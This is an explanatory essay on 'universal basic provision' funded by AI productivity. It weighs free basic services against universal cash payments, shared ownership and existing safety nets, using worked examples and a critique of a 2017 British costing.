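# Universal basic provision funded by AI productivity, with higher incomes for scarce skills

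## What the proposal says and the terms needed to judge it

Universal basic provision is a proposal for sharing the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) may create. Everyone, whatever they earned, would receive a guaranteed baseline of goods, services and access to AI, funded by AI's output. Anyone who wanted more would earn it with skills that stay rare after machines take over most ordinary work. For example, a person might live in a free flat, consult a free AI doctor, and pay for holidays by playing the cello at weddings.

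Most households live on wages, and the proposal responds to the worry that AI will do the work those wages now pay for. A country could then produce far more than it does today while many of its people lose their claim to a share of the output. The best-known remedy is universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test and no duty to work. Universal basic provision would supply the baseline mainly as goods and services rather than money.

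### Where the phrase comes from

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and then chief executive of Microsoft AI, brought the phrase into public use in an April 2025 YouTube interview with Jules Terpak. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says we won't need "hard dollars"*, he described intelligence as becoming "cheap and basically abundant" and compared access to it with having a support team to help carry out an idea. He reasoned that money and intelligence both help people get things done, so someone with a capable AI would need fewer dollars, though still some. A post on X summarising the interview went further, with the slogan "Not cash. Capability."

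Suleyman said that he first suggested the idea in 2016 or 2017, but his writing from that time is vaguer. Suleyman (2017), in *Fair AI needs a fair society. How do we deliver?*, asked for ways to distribute the benefits of AI widely and fairly, but did not use the phrase "universal basic provision" or describe a baseline. He has not always contrasted provision with cash. In May 2023 he told a conference in San Francisco that people who lost their jobs to AI would need "material compensation", and Hetzner (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder warns governments seriously need to find solutions*, reported that one form he had in mind was UBI. In *Will AI Save Humanity or End It?*, a 2025 episode of What Now with Trevor Noah, he predicted mass job displacement within 20 years and wanted governments to tax and redistribute.

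His universal basic provision concerns access to AI. It does not include housing or food, or a plan for people to earn more with scarce skills. The wider baseline comes from a separate tradition called universal basic services (UBS), in which free public services cover basic needs. Researchers at University College London (UCL), who costed such a scheme for Britain, proposed in Prospect's *Forget a basic income* to add housing, food, transport and internet access to the health care and schooling that the British state already provides free. The second half of the proposal draws on economists who expect some human work to keep its price. No author appears to have set out both halves as one scheme, and nobody has specified how generous the baseline would be or which skills would count as scarce.

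The two-tier structure is much older than AI. In the nineteenth century, followers of the French socialist Charles Fourier planned associations of about two thousand people that would first set aside a minimum for every member, whether or not they could work. The members would then divide the rest of the product among labour, capital and talent. The modern proposal has a close outline, with AI in place of the association's farms and workshops, except that the Fourierists gave capital an explicit share.

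### What each half assumes

The guaranteed baseline depends on AI producing a surplus that the public can draw on. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculated that in a model economy, AI about five to six times as productive as existing automation could finance a cash UBI worth 11 percent of national output from its profits, with no additional taxes and no new jobs. A baseline made of goods also depends on the prices of those goods. Suleyman, in the Noah interview, expected energy to become 10 to 100 times cheaper by 2045, which would lower the cost of much else. The same does not apply to land in the middle of a city, which is part of the cost of providing housing there.

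Higher incomes for scarce skills depend on two further things: people must still want more than the baseline, and some of what they want must be something that other people can sell them. The first seems safe. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes the point that abundance, however large, stays finite, so societies will still need some way of deciding who gets what, and prices are the likely one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks.)

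The second is less certain. The economist Alex Imas argues for it in *What will be scarce?*, where he expects richer households to spend more on things whose value depends on the person who provides them, such as teaching, therapy or craft. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, judged this a mistake and began to hire more baristas per store. The company concluded that customers were paying for hospitality as well as coffee. But Imas thinks the share of income going to workers as a group may well shrink.

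The two assumptions are in tension, because the more work AI can do, the more output there is to pay for a baseline and the fewer skills remain scarce. The tension would be greatest under full automation, meaning AI able to do every economically valuable task without people. Imas relies on buyers who want a human being even where a machine would do the job equally well. But David Autor and Neil Thompson, two researchers whose work Imas discusses, also consider a future in which human expertise loses its economic value. Most people would then have only the baseline, and the larger incomes would go to people who owned assets.

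### The terms

An in-kind transfer is a benefit that people receive as a good or service rather than as money, such as a free bus pass. Supporters of a "Social Guarantee", writing in The Political Quarterly, describe such benefits as a "virtual" income that people have alongside their cash. The term fits because a free bus pass leaves a household better off by roughly the fares it would have paid, which means a household that never takes the bus gains nothing.

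The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. If a country's income is 100 and wages make up 60 of it, the labour share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent. If AI then doubles income to 200 while wages stay at 60, the labour share falls to 30 percent. The labour share can therefore fall while wages hold steady or even rise, but ownership of capital then matters more in determining who gets what.

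Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a person or an asset in its present use, usually because the supply is limited. A power station that would keep running for 50 per unit of electricity, but can charge 90 because data centres have no other supplier, earns a rent of 40. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that when production is nearly free, the lasting profit often goes to whoever owns the scarce input, with energy as the main example. This matters for funding because a tax that took only part of the 40 would leave the station running. Similarly, a singer who would perform for 30,000 a year but earns 300,000 is receiving mostly rent.

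The skill premium is the extra pay that a scarce skill commands over ordinary work. If a labourer earns 15 an hour and an electrician 40, the premium is 25. Automation can raise or lower it. In Autor and Thompson's account, as Imas summarises it, accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work was more specialised, fewer people qualified for it, and wages rose. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, whose employment grew while their wages fell.

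The withdrawal rate is the amount of benefit lost for each extra unit of money earned. At a rate of 60 percent, someone who earns another 100 loses 60 of benefit and is 40 better off. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post recommends a "negative income tax" for the age of AI. This would top up the incomes of people with low earnings and taper as they earn more. Earning more always leaves them better off if the withdrawal rate is below 100 percent, but at 95 percent they would keep only 5 of each extra 100.

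### Three people and three baselines

This example ignores taxes and compares three people who earn nothing, 15,000 and 200,000 a year. Under (a), each receives services worth 20,000. Under (b), each receives 20,000 in cash. Under (c), the state pays a means-tested cash benefit of 20,000 minus 60 percent of the person's earnings. The person earning 15,000 loses 9,000 of the benefit and keeps 11,000. The benefit reaches zero at earnings of about 33,300.

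| Earnings | Total under (a), services | Total under (b), cash | Total under (c), means-tested | Kept from an extra 1,000 under (a) or (b) | Kept from an extra 1,000 under (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000, none of it cash | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 15,000 | 35,000, of which 15,000 cash | 35,000 | 26,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 200,000 | 220,000, of which 200,000 cash | 220,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

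The totals are the same for services and cash, but the person with no earnings lives very differently under the two. Under (a) she has a home and meals but no money for anything the state doesn't provide, which is why even Suleyman concedes that people will need some money. The table also values the services at what they cost, which can be more than they are worth to the recipient. The person on 200,000 probably has a house already and would not pay 20,000 for a public flat.

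The reward for work is the same under (a) and (b). The UCL researchers, quoted by the Scottish Community Alliance (2018), made this argument for free services, saying that if people get them regardless of work status, "there is no disincentive effect from the loss of access". That is correct, but some people may still work less because, with 20,000 guaranteed, they need the money less. The table cannot show how many.

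The means-tested benefit (c) has the same effect on the two poorer people as a 60 percent tax, while the richest of the three keeps everything they earn. Its advantage is that it costs 31,000 for the three people together, compared with 60,000 under either (a) or (b).

The result also depends on who pays that bill. Suppose the money came from a flat tax on these three people's earnings. Schemes (a) and (b) would need a rate of about 28 percent, and everyone would keep about 720 of an extra 1,000 earned. Scheme (c) would need only about 14 percent, but the two poorer people would also lose benefit as they earned more, so they would keep about 256, while the richest would keep about 856. The person on 200,000 would end up with about 171,000 under (c) but only about 164,000 under the universal schemes, even though (c) pays him no benefit.

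If AI profits covered the cost instead, and firms did not raise prices to recover the money, there would be no tax on earnings and the 1,000 in the table would not change. This is much of the proposal's appeal, because a universal baseline funded by workers takes a noticeable share of every wage, including those of people with scarce skills.

### The four positions

The rivals to universal basic provision each have prominent supporters, some of whom back more than one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that UBI could become necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains to pay for it. As Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reported, he also wants tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid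 jobs. Those two measures belong with the position that relies on wages and safety nets. They keep the labour market as the main source of income and soften the falls. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) has a similar division by circumstance: UBI is expensive and may reduce productivity and the supply of labour, but some form of it may become necessary if automation is nearly complete. (Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which need not mean full automation.)

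Advocates of shared ownership object that a payment still leaves a few people owning the source of the income. In the most extreme scenarios, according to Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, redistributing income would treat only the symptoms. Some proposals for shared ownership would give every citizen income-producing assets such as shares, an approach called universal basic capital (UBC). Others would have the state hold the assets in a sovereign wealth fund and use the returns to pay for services or dividends. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a variant called "universal basic compute", in which, the Berggruen Institute explains, each person would get a portion of a powerful AI that they could use, sell or donate.

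*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts these schemes by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. Under UBI, citizens can influence how the state taxes and regulates firms only by voting. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state the powers of a shareholder, and UBC gives those powers directly to citizens. The categories overlap in practice. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services, so shared ownership could finance a baseline of either cash or services.

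| Position | What it gives people | Who controls it | Where extra income comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic provision | Goods, services and access to AI | The public bodies and firms that supply them | Scarce skills |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | The state sets the payment; recipients decide how to spend it | Any paid work, business or savings |
| Shared ownership of AI capital | Shares, or dividends from a public fund | Citizens as shareholders, or the state on their behalf | Work, and returns on any further assets |
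| Wages, prices and existing safety nets | Pay, cheaper goods, and benefits for those who qualify | Employers and customers; the state for benefits | Work, business and private investment |

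## Guaranteeing goods and services directly

Money lets people choose what to buy, so anyone who would rather give them a flat and a bus pass has to explain why those things deserve special treatment. Ian Gough, a social policy scholar at the London School of Economics, answers that people have needs as well as wants, and that the two differ. He has developed this argument in detail, starting with a 1991 book he wrote with Len Doyal.

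### Why needs differ from wants

Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, defines a need as whatever a person must have to avoid serious harm, which means losing the ability to take part in society and pursue one's own goals, whatever they are. He names health and autonomy as the two basic needs and lists what people everywhere require to secure them, including clean water, food, housing, health care, education and close relationships. Unlike wants, needs depend on facts about the world rather than on a person's state of mind, so a diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it.

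Needs are also plural, so satisfying one does not make up for failing to satisfy another. More schooling does not help a starving child. Standard economics assumes that preferences do allow such trade-offs, so that enough extra of one good can make up for losing a little of another. This makes it reasonable to sum up a household's position in a single income figure. If Gough is right, that figure can be high while someone in the household lacks something essential.

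Needs can also be satisfied, whereas wants have no obvious end. More food, for example, improves a hungry person's health only up to a point. Gough therefore aims for sufficiency, which means bringing everyone up to a threshold. His theory does not cover how much inequality to allow above that threshold, so it is compatible with people with scarce skills earning far more than others. He admits that health care fits this approach badly, because huge sums can still buy small improvements in health. Guaranteeing "enough" medicine could therefore be very expensive.

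Someone with enough money could buy both food and housing, so the argument so far doesn't show that the state should supply them. Gough (2020) fills this gap in *The Case for Universal Basic Services* by arguing that markets often supply necessities badly. In networks such as water, power and phones, a single supplier is usually cheapest, but an unregulated private owner can then overcharge people who have no alternative. Customers also spend time comparing providers and may know too little to choose well. I don't see comparable problems in the market for bread.

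 Many shops sell it and most buyers know what they like, so the argument is much stronger for a water network than for food.

### The social wage

Anna Coote of the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, and Andrew Percy of UCL turned these ideas into a policy programme. *Universal Basic Services* (Coote, Kasliwal and Percy, 2019) defines "basic" as sufficient rather than minimal, and "universal" as meaning that everyone is entitled to a service if they need it, whether or not they can pay. A heart operation is a universal service in this sense, although few people ever have one.

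They argue that people can secure many essentials only by pooling money and sharing risks. The result is a "social wage", the value of a public service to its user. Gough reports that in 27 OECD countries in the late 2000s, public services were worth 76 percent of disposable income for the poorest fifth of people and 14 percent for the richest fifth. Schools and health care made up most of that value.

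Those percentages are weaker evidence for services than they seem. If the richest fifth had about five and a half times the income of the poorest fifth, any benefit worth the same amount to everyone would produce them, whether it was a service or cash. They show that universal benefits help the poor most in proportion to income, which supporters of UBI also believe.

Health care gives better evidence for collective provision in particular. Coote and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which the United States spent the equivalent of £6,311 per person on health and Britain £2,777, yet Americans lived 78.8 years on average and Britons 81.4. Diet, income and many other factors also affect lifespan, so medicine cannot explain the whole difference. Still, the mainly private system cost more than twice as much per person with no visible advantage in lifespan. Coote and colleagues also argue that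 shared services build solidarity, citing stronger social ties in Nordic countries with more universal services. But people who already trust each other may be more willing to pay for such services.

### The 2017 plan for Britain

Portes, Reed and Percy (2017), in *Social prosperity for the future*, priced the four services that the UCL scheme would add.

Housing would cost £13.0bn a year. The state would build 1.5 million homes over seven years, at £189,000 each, and charge no rent or council tax (the local property tax). Borrowing the £283.5bn over 30 years at 1.8 percent would cost £12.3bn a year. Tax relief and help with utility bills, which existing council tenants would also receive, would add £4.9bn, and the state would save £4.2bn in housing benefit. If the interest rate were 5 percent, repaying the loan would cost about £18.4bn a year.

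Food would cost £4.0bn. This would pay for seven free meals a week for each person in the 2.2 million households that had worried about running out of food, at £1.87 a meal plus overheads. The paper also considered a community food service open to everyone, which would have cost £21.2bn, but called it "aspirational".

The transport budget of £5.2bn would give everyone the free bus pass that older people already have. Reed estimated this figure by scaling up the cost of the existing passes. An estimate based on current spending on fares would be only about £2bn, but people would travel more if buses were free.

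Information costs £19.9bn, nearly half the budget. It covers broadband at £5 a week per household, a phone at £3.50 per adult and the television licence at £2.80 per household. Of the four, it comes closest to a benefit that everyone would receive, and Suleyman's universal access to AI would be a natural addition.

The four services together would cost £42.16bn, or 2.3 percent of UK GDP. To pay for them, the government would cut the amount people can earn before paying income tax from £11,500 to £4,300. This would raise about £45bn, enough to fund £3bn of new local government as well. At the basic tax rate of 20 percent, someone earning £20,000 would pay £1,440 more a year. In the authors' model, the poorest tenth of households would be 30 percent better off on average, while the richest seven-tenths would lose about 2 percent.

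| Service | Cost per year | Claimed weekly value to a user | Claimed weekly average in the poorest tenth | Weekly amount if paid equally in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | £13.0bn | £86.87 | £39.48 | £3.85 |
| Food | £4.0bn | £12.96 | £24.88 | £1.19 |
| Transport | £5.2bn | £21.20 | £2.44 | £1.54 |
| Information | £19.9bn | £5.43 | £5.43 | £5.88 |
| Published total | £42.16bn | £126.46 | £83.23 | £12.47 |

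### Testing the comparison with cash

On these figures, someone who used every service would gain ten times as much as from an equal cash payment, and the average household in the poorest tenth would gain nearly seven times as much. Portes and colleagues' own annexes don't support their conclusion that services "always deliver greater value for the same expenditure".

The figures mix amounts per person and per household. For food, £12.96 is the value to a user living alone, while £24.88 is the average per household in the poorest tenth. The average is almost double because it counts £12.96 a head for a household of 2.4 people, with 80 percent of households taking the meals. The housing figure is also per household, but the cash figure is per person, dividing the budget among about 65 million people, including children. An average household would receive about £30 a week in cash.

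There are two other errors. The four averages for the poorest tenth add up to £72.23, not £83.23. Information looks undervalued at £5.43, since the prices in the annex come to £11.30 even for someone living alone and about £14 for an average household. With all three corrections, the poorest tenth would get services worth roughly £81 a week per household, compared with £30 in cash, so the ratio falls from nearly seven to less than three.

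The rest of the gap comes from who receives the money. The authors assumed that all the new homes would go to the poorest fifth of households, 55 percent of them to the poorest tenth, and that all the free meals would go to the poorest tenth. They compared this with cash paid to everyone. Suppose the government instead paid out the housing and food budgets in cash, split between the same groups in the same proportions, and shared the remaining money equally. The poorest tenth would then receive about £96 a week per household, more than the £81 in services.

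Cash is not clearly better than building homes, because the calculation leaves out some advantages of building. It values a free home at the average social rent after housing benefit, which is only £52 a week, and many tenants would pay a private landlord more than that. The state would also still own the homes after repaying the loan. And 1.5 million new homes would ease a shortage, whereas some of the cash might go towards higher rents. These advantages don't apply to free meals. The food budget would give each recipient about £15 a week in cash, compared with meals worth £12.96. Trials that give some people goods and others money are a better test than this kind of accounting.

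### Room to earn more

Portes and colleagues wanted to preserve "the intrinsic value of monetary reward for contribution". People would keep using the free buses and broadband however much they earned, and would spend their wages on everything else. They also hoped lower living costs would make more kinds of small paid work worthwhile, such as repairs. Someone who pays no rent can afford to mend bicycles for very little.

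Employers might also benefit. The paper calculates that someone using every service could come out ahead even if basic pay fell by up to 30 percent. It presents this as useful flexibility, but firms could also capture part of the baseline's value by paying less.

The tax change would reduce what low earners gain from working. Someone earning £8,000 a year paid no income tax under the old allowance but would pay £740 under the new one. Funding the services from AI profits could avoid this, but the 2017 plan relies on ordinary income tax. Portes expected automation to favour people with scarce technical or analytic skills, along with the owners and managers of successful firms. He feared that a state dependent on a small number of high earners would find it harder to pay for welfare, because those earners could resist or avoid the taxes.

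### Are the services really universal?

Guy Standing, an economist who advocates basic income, objects that much of the plan is ordinary targeted welfare under a new name. In *Why ‘Universal Basic Services’ is no alternative to Basic Income*, he asks how officials would judge who needed a free home without a means test, and whether they would evict tenants whose circumstances improved. He says that people who leave British benefits for low-paid work in effect lose about 80 percent of what they earn as their benefits are withdrawn, and that they would keep even less if they also lost free meals.

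One reply is that, under Coote and Percy's definition of "universal", a service can be open to everyone who needs it without everyone using it. This works well for medicine, where a doctor can judge the need and hardly anyone would make themselves ill to get an operation, but less well for food and housing, which everyone needs all the time. Portes and colleagues concede that their housing and food schemes "would not be 'universal'". Opening the food service to everyone would raise the total budget from £42bn to about £59bn, and free housing for everyone would cost far more.

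Standing also doubts the £42bn cost estimate. It doesn't cover childcare or adult social care, which later versions of UBS added while dropping free food and housing. He cites an estimate of £33bn a year for free childcare, which its supporters reduce to £1.7bn by counting extra employment, higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. The bus budget has a similar gap, because more than 3,000 British routes had closed in a decade and a free pass is useless where no bus runs. Gough agrees, and adds investment worth 0.63 percent of GDP to the 0.26 percent needed for free travel, which more than triples the cost.

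### Who decides what people need?

According to Standing, supporters of basic income admit they don't know what other people need, while supporters of UBS claim to know and promise to supply it. Gough accepts that officials and academics might claim too much authority over other people's lives. He proposes combining expert knowledge, on nutrition for example, with what people know from their own experience. He suggests doing this in forums like the Irish citizens' assembly of 2016–2018, whose work led to the referendum that legalised abortion.

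An assembly could sensibly decide whether a town should spend more on buses or childcare, but it would do little for a resident who was outvoted. Standing's best evidence here comes from Germany's long-term care insurance. Three-quarters of recipients choose cash over free services worth more, because the cash lets relatives or friends look after them at home. Gough recommends the same scheme as a possible model for Britain. A baseline could copy it by guaranteeing each service and letting people take a smaller sum of money instead.

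Will Stronge, chief executive of the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, argues in *UBS* (2020) that services cannot cover most of what people regard as basic. In surveys he cites from 1983, 1999 and 2012, majorities of the British public said everyone should be able to afford warm coats, children's toys, presents and celebrations on special occasions. People would mind the state choosing their clothes or their children's birthday presents, though few mind which bus collects them. A single parent in Belfast described the guilt and low self-esteem that can remain after the basics are covered.

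UBS supporters have largely conceded this point. Coote and colleagues say that people need adequate income support as well as services, and the 2017 plan included an optional £20 a week for everyone. After savings on existing benefits, that payment would have cost another £44.5bn a year and required abolishing the tax-free allowance altogether. Stronge's follow-up question, whether people should have to look for work to get the cash they need, is harder for UBS supporters. He complains that those who reject basic income in favour of services never answer it.

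The surveys also bear on whether needs can be satisfied. In 1983, 43 percent of the public thought a telephone was necessary, and by 2012 the figure was 77 percent. The share who thought a weekly roast was necessary fell from a majority to 36 percent. Gough can answer that the need to take part in society stayed the same, while the goods that satisfy it changed. That answer is consistent with his theory, but the cost of meeting the need could still rise. If AI made a country much richer, people would probably come to regard more things as necessary, and a baseline fixed at today's standard would start to look like poverty.

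### Proposals and programmes since 2025

Stronge's institute has since published its own UBS proposal, *Universal Basic Services* (Jones, Mullally and Siravo, 2025), which calls for "public luxury", meaning services that are generous and attractive as well as sufficient. It proposes a public food service with community dining, much more public housing, free local transport and broadband, and good libraries, galleries and outdoor swimming pools. This answers the worry that free services will be grim and used only by people with no alternative, though it would presumably cost more than the 2017 plan. Just Society's *Universal Basic Income and Services* (2025) combines the rival approaches, proposing an unconditional income alongside guaranteed housing, energy, transport and digital access.

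South Korea is trying parts of both on a large scale. Its government plans to supply 240,000 public housing units a year through 2030, which President Lee Jae Myung called the highest level on record, according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls for swift public housing supply to help stabilize market* (2026). The 2017 British plan would have required about 214,000 a year, so at least one government is prepared to attempt building at that pace. But Lee wants the homes to help residents move towards buying their own, which is a different aim from providing permanent free flats.

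The country is also running a basic income pilot in 17 rural counties with shrinking populations. Residents receive 150,000 won (about $112) a month in gift vouchers, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme* (2026). The vouchers give people more choice than a free meal or bus pass would. Lee said the vouchers were supporting livelihoods and local businesses, and that the government would extend the scheme to more farming and fishing communities.

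## Paying everyone cash instead

Guy Standing objects to free services on the grounds that nobody knows what other people need. This is also the simplest argument for universal basic income, since people who receive money can decide for themselves. Money is also easier to hand out fairly than food or housing, because officials have fewer chances to waste it or favour their friends.

Ordinary welfare payments have these advantages too, so Van Parijs and Vanderborght, in *Basic income*, argue mainly from three features that ordinary welfare lacks: each person receives the money separately, rich and poor receive the same amount, and nobody has to look for work. Philippe Van Parijs is a Belgian philosopher and the best-known academic defender of basic income.

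### The power to accept or refuse a job

Paying each person separately gives a woman with no earnings money of her own, so she has more say over household spending and can leave more easily. Welfare schemes usually pay two people less if they live together, because sharing a home is cheaper. This discourages people from living together and obliges officials to find out who lives with whom. A basic income avoids both problems, but a payment that just covers the costs of living alone is more than each member of a couple needs.

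Dropping the means test gets money to people who would otherwise miss it. In 2014, only about half of the people entitled to France's main minimum-income benefit were receiving it. Some people don't know they qualify, and others are ashamed to apply. A universal payment also makes work less risky. Someone who takes a three-month job can lose a means-tested benefit and then wait months to get it back, whereas a basic income continues whether or not they are working.

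Without a work requirement, people can also turn down bad jobs. Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue that the work requirement and the means test have to be removed together. If the state paid only people who worked, employers could offer low wages for unpleasant jobs because staff would lose the payment if they quit. If it paid only poor people, they would gain little from taking a modest job. With neither condition, a young man might accept low pay to train with a violin maker but refuse to clean a slaughterhouse at night. The slaughterhouse would then have to raise wages, improve the job or buy a machine to do it. Average pay could rise or fall, because some people would accept less for work they liked.

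Threatening to refuse a job can raise its pay only if the employer needs a person to do it. If AI could clean the slaughterhouse for less, nobody would offer the young man a raise. The argument therefore weakens as machines take over more work, and it is weakest under full automation, when people would most need a basic income.

### A share of inherited knowledge

The other main argument for basic income would hold even if nobody had a job to refuse. In a passage quoted by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), Van Parijs describes most of people's real income as a "gift from nature", enlarged by the capital, technology and institutions that earlier generations left behind. Since nobody alive earned this gift, he thinks everyone has an equal claim to it. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI research, tried to estimate the gift's size by comparing the richest nations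 with the poorest. In a passage reposted in *UBI and flat tax* (2010), he concluded that shared "social capital" produces at least about 90 percent of income in rich societies.

*Universal Basic Income Is Your Productivity Dividend*, by the American campaigner Scott Santens, applies the argument to AI. Santens points out that AI models learned from text, images and sound that billions of people created, and that nobody can tell whose work mattered most. American taxpayers also paid for much of the early research. He concludes that citizens are in effect shareholders in AI and that a basic income is their dividend.

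This is a good argument for sharing, but it doesn't settle how much to share or with whom. Simon's comparison suggests that a nurse earns far more in Norway than she would in a very poor country, but 90 percent of her pay wouldn't necessarily continue if she stopped working, because inherited knowledge produces nothing until somebody uses it. AI weakens this objection, since it could use that knowledge with few people involved. But Santens proposes a dividend for Americans, although the people who wrote the training data live all over the world.

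An equal claim also doesn't have to be paid in cash. Santens objects that no company doubts its stockholders can handle money and pays them in food or housing instead. That is a fair point about respecting people's choices, but the state could also meet the claim by giving everyone shares.

### Who in AI supports it, and on what terms

More than 1,000 people have signed The AI Pledge for Humanity, which Santens founded. They include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Signatories promise to champion UBI, support cash programmes and invest "meaningfully" from whatever they earn through AI. The pledge sets no percentage, so a billionaire could keep the promise with a small donation.

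Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wants a "universal high income". In an April 2026 post he called federal cheques the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Karl Widerquist (2026), a long-standing UBI advocate, replies in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that this is UBI under a new name. He says that he and Van Parijs have always wanted the highest payment an economy can sustain. But by September, according to Hilotin (2026) in *Elon Musk*, Musk was arguing at the White House that AI would increase demand for human labour. If he is right, unemployment is no longer much of a reason for the cheques.

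Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that he had advised people in Downing Street that UBI was a good idea, HRreview reported. But in September 2025 he said that it "won't deal with human dignity", according to Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*. The two statements are compatible, because a payment can replace a wage without replacing the other things people value in a job.

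Dario Amodei sets the most explicit conditions for UBI. He would try to protect jobs first, and turn to UBI only after a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour. Even then, he writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* of supporting "a significant fraction of the labor force", which may not mean everyone. He mentions universal capital accounts as another option.

His company's plan follows the same order. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* outlines responses to three levels of disruption. At about 5 percent unemployment, it recommends retraining grants and wage insurance, and at 10 percent, more generous unemployment insurance. Basic income appears only under "unprecedented" unemployment, as one possibility alongside sovereign wealth funds and shared equity. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five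 years (Fortune, 2026). Because American unemployment reached roughly 25 percent in the 1930s, even the level he warned of would not literally be unprecedented, and so would not meet Anthropic's condition for considering a basic income.

Campaigners think this would mean waiting too long. BIEN's *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026) argues that the best case for UBI never depended on paid work disappearing. Widerquist likewise says that unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s, and that the trouble with automation has been low pay and insecurity, which half a century of growth failed to cure. Another problem is that unemployment insurance requires a record of previous work, according to the economist Ioana Marinescu, cited in Rogelberg's *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (2026). A graduate who never gets a first job because of AI would receive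 nothing.

### What it costs

Santens proposes $1,400 a month for every American adult, slightly above the poverty line for someone living alone, and $500 for every child. With roughly 270 million adults and 73 million children, the gross cost would be about $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government collects in total revenue. The amount moving from some people to others would be far smaller, because much of the money would go to people who paid for it themselves.

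Suppose three people earn 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 a year. Each receives 12,000, and a flat 20 percent tax on their earnings covers the cost.

| Earnings | New tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | +8,000 |
| 60,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | −8,000 |

The gross cost is 36,000, but only 8,000 moves from one person to another. The person on 60,000 receives 12,000 and pays all of it back. The state could reach the same result by charging the highest earner 8,000 and sending it to the lowest, which is a negative income tax. Van Parijs (2004) accepts in *Basic Income* that the two can produce identical incomes. The remaining difference is mainly timing, because a basic income arrives in advance, while a negative income tax may have to wait until the state knows what someone earned.

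Widerquist estimates that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of GDP, down from over 9 percent half a century ago. This must be a net cost, because Santens's payments, which are set close to the poverty line, would cost about 16 percent of GDP gross.

Net cost is the right measure of who gains and who loses, but it doesn't show how the reward for work changes. The person on 60,000 is no better or worse off, but keeps only 800 of the next 1,000 earned instead of all 1,000. Econlib's *Chris Freiman's Unpersuasive Case for a UBI* estimates that one American proposal would require raising tax rates by about half, which would take the top rate of income tax from 39.6 to 59.4 percent. A surgeon or star programmer would then keep about a third less of each extra dollar. This weaker reward is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on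 people developing scarce skills.

Funding the payments from publicly owned oil or from AI profits would avoid it, as long as the state could collect the money without reducing output.

### People with greater needs

Equal payments leave people with greater needs worse off than others. If a wheelchair user spends 500 a month on care and equipment, a payment of 1,200 leaves her with 700 for everything else, while her neighbour has the full 1,200. In *Justifying Basic Income?*, Gough (1996) saw a resemblance between Van Parijs's highest sustainable income and his own aim of meeting needs as fully as possible, but attributed their disagreements to very different ethical goals. For Gough, the wheelchair user's lower standard of living would count against the scheme even though she received the same payment.

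Van Parijs and Vanderborght reply that a basic income should be a floor under existing benefits, with supplements for people in special circumstances. They mention a Belgian proposal for about €600 a month. Under their rules, a disabled person who already received €1,000 in benefits would get €600 unconditionally and a €400 supplement. Her total would stay the same, but €600 of it would no longer depend on an assessment.

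This answers the objection, but it gives up some of the simplicity that attracts people to UBI. Officials would still have to decide who was disabled and how much help each person needed. In Social Europe's *Basic Income And Social Democracy*, Van Parijs concedes that means-tested top-ups would have to continue, though he expects fewer people to need them.

### Prices and rents

Musk claims that his payments would not cause inflation because AI and robots will increase output faster than the money supply grows. The standard way to check this is with the equation MV = Py. M is the amount of money, V is how often people spend each unit of it in a year, P is the price level and y is the quantity of goods and services. If V stays constant and the government creates 10 percent more money, prices hold steady when output also grows by 10 percent. If output grows by only 5 percent, prices rise by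 nearly 5 percent.

Musk's claim is therefore correct if output grows that fast. But the American money supply is about $22 trillion, so paying for Santens's $5 trillion with new money would expand it by more than a fifth in the first year. Output would have to grow just as much, and it normally grows 2 or 3 percent a year. V might rise as well, since poorer households tend to spend extra money sooner than rich ones. In late 2025 Musk guessed that output would outpace money within three years, while the commentators cited by Fortune (2025) mostly expected AI only to slow price rises. Widerquist calls Musk's prediction possible but naive, and would tax wealthier people to hold back their spending.

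Taxes would make the rest of the problem much smaller, because they move existing money around. But even if Musk is right about average prices, he can be wrong about particular goods. Suppose the households in a town spend 700 on manufactured goods and 300 on rent. New payments double their total spending, which they divide in the same proportions. Robots quadruple the supply of manufactured goods, so those prices halve. Nobody can build more flats in the town, so rents double. What cost 1,000 before now costs 950, so measured prices fall by 5 percent. But a tenant who used to spend half her money on rent would pay 25 percent more for the same purchases.

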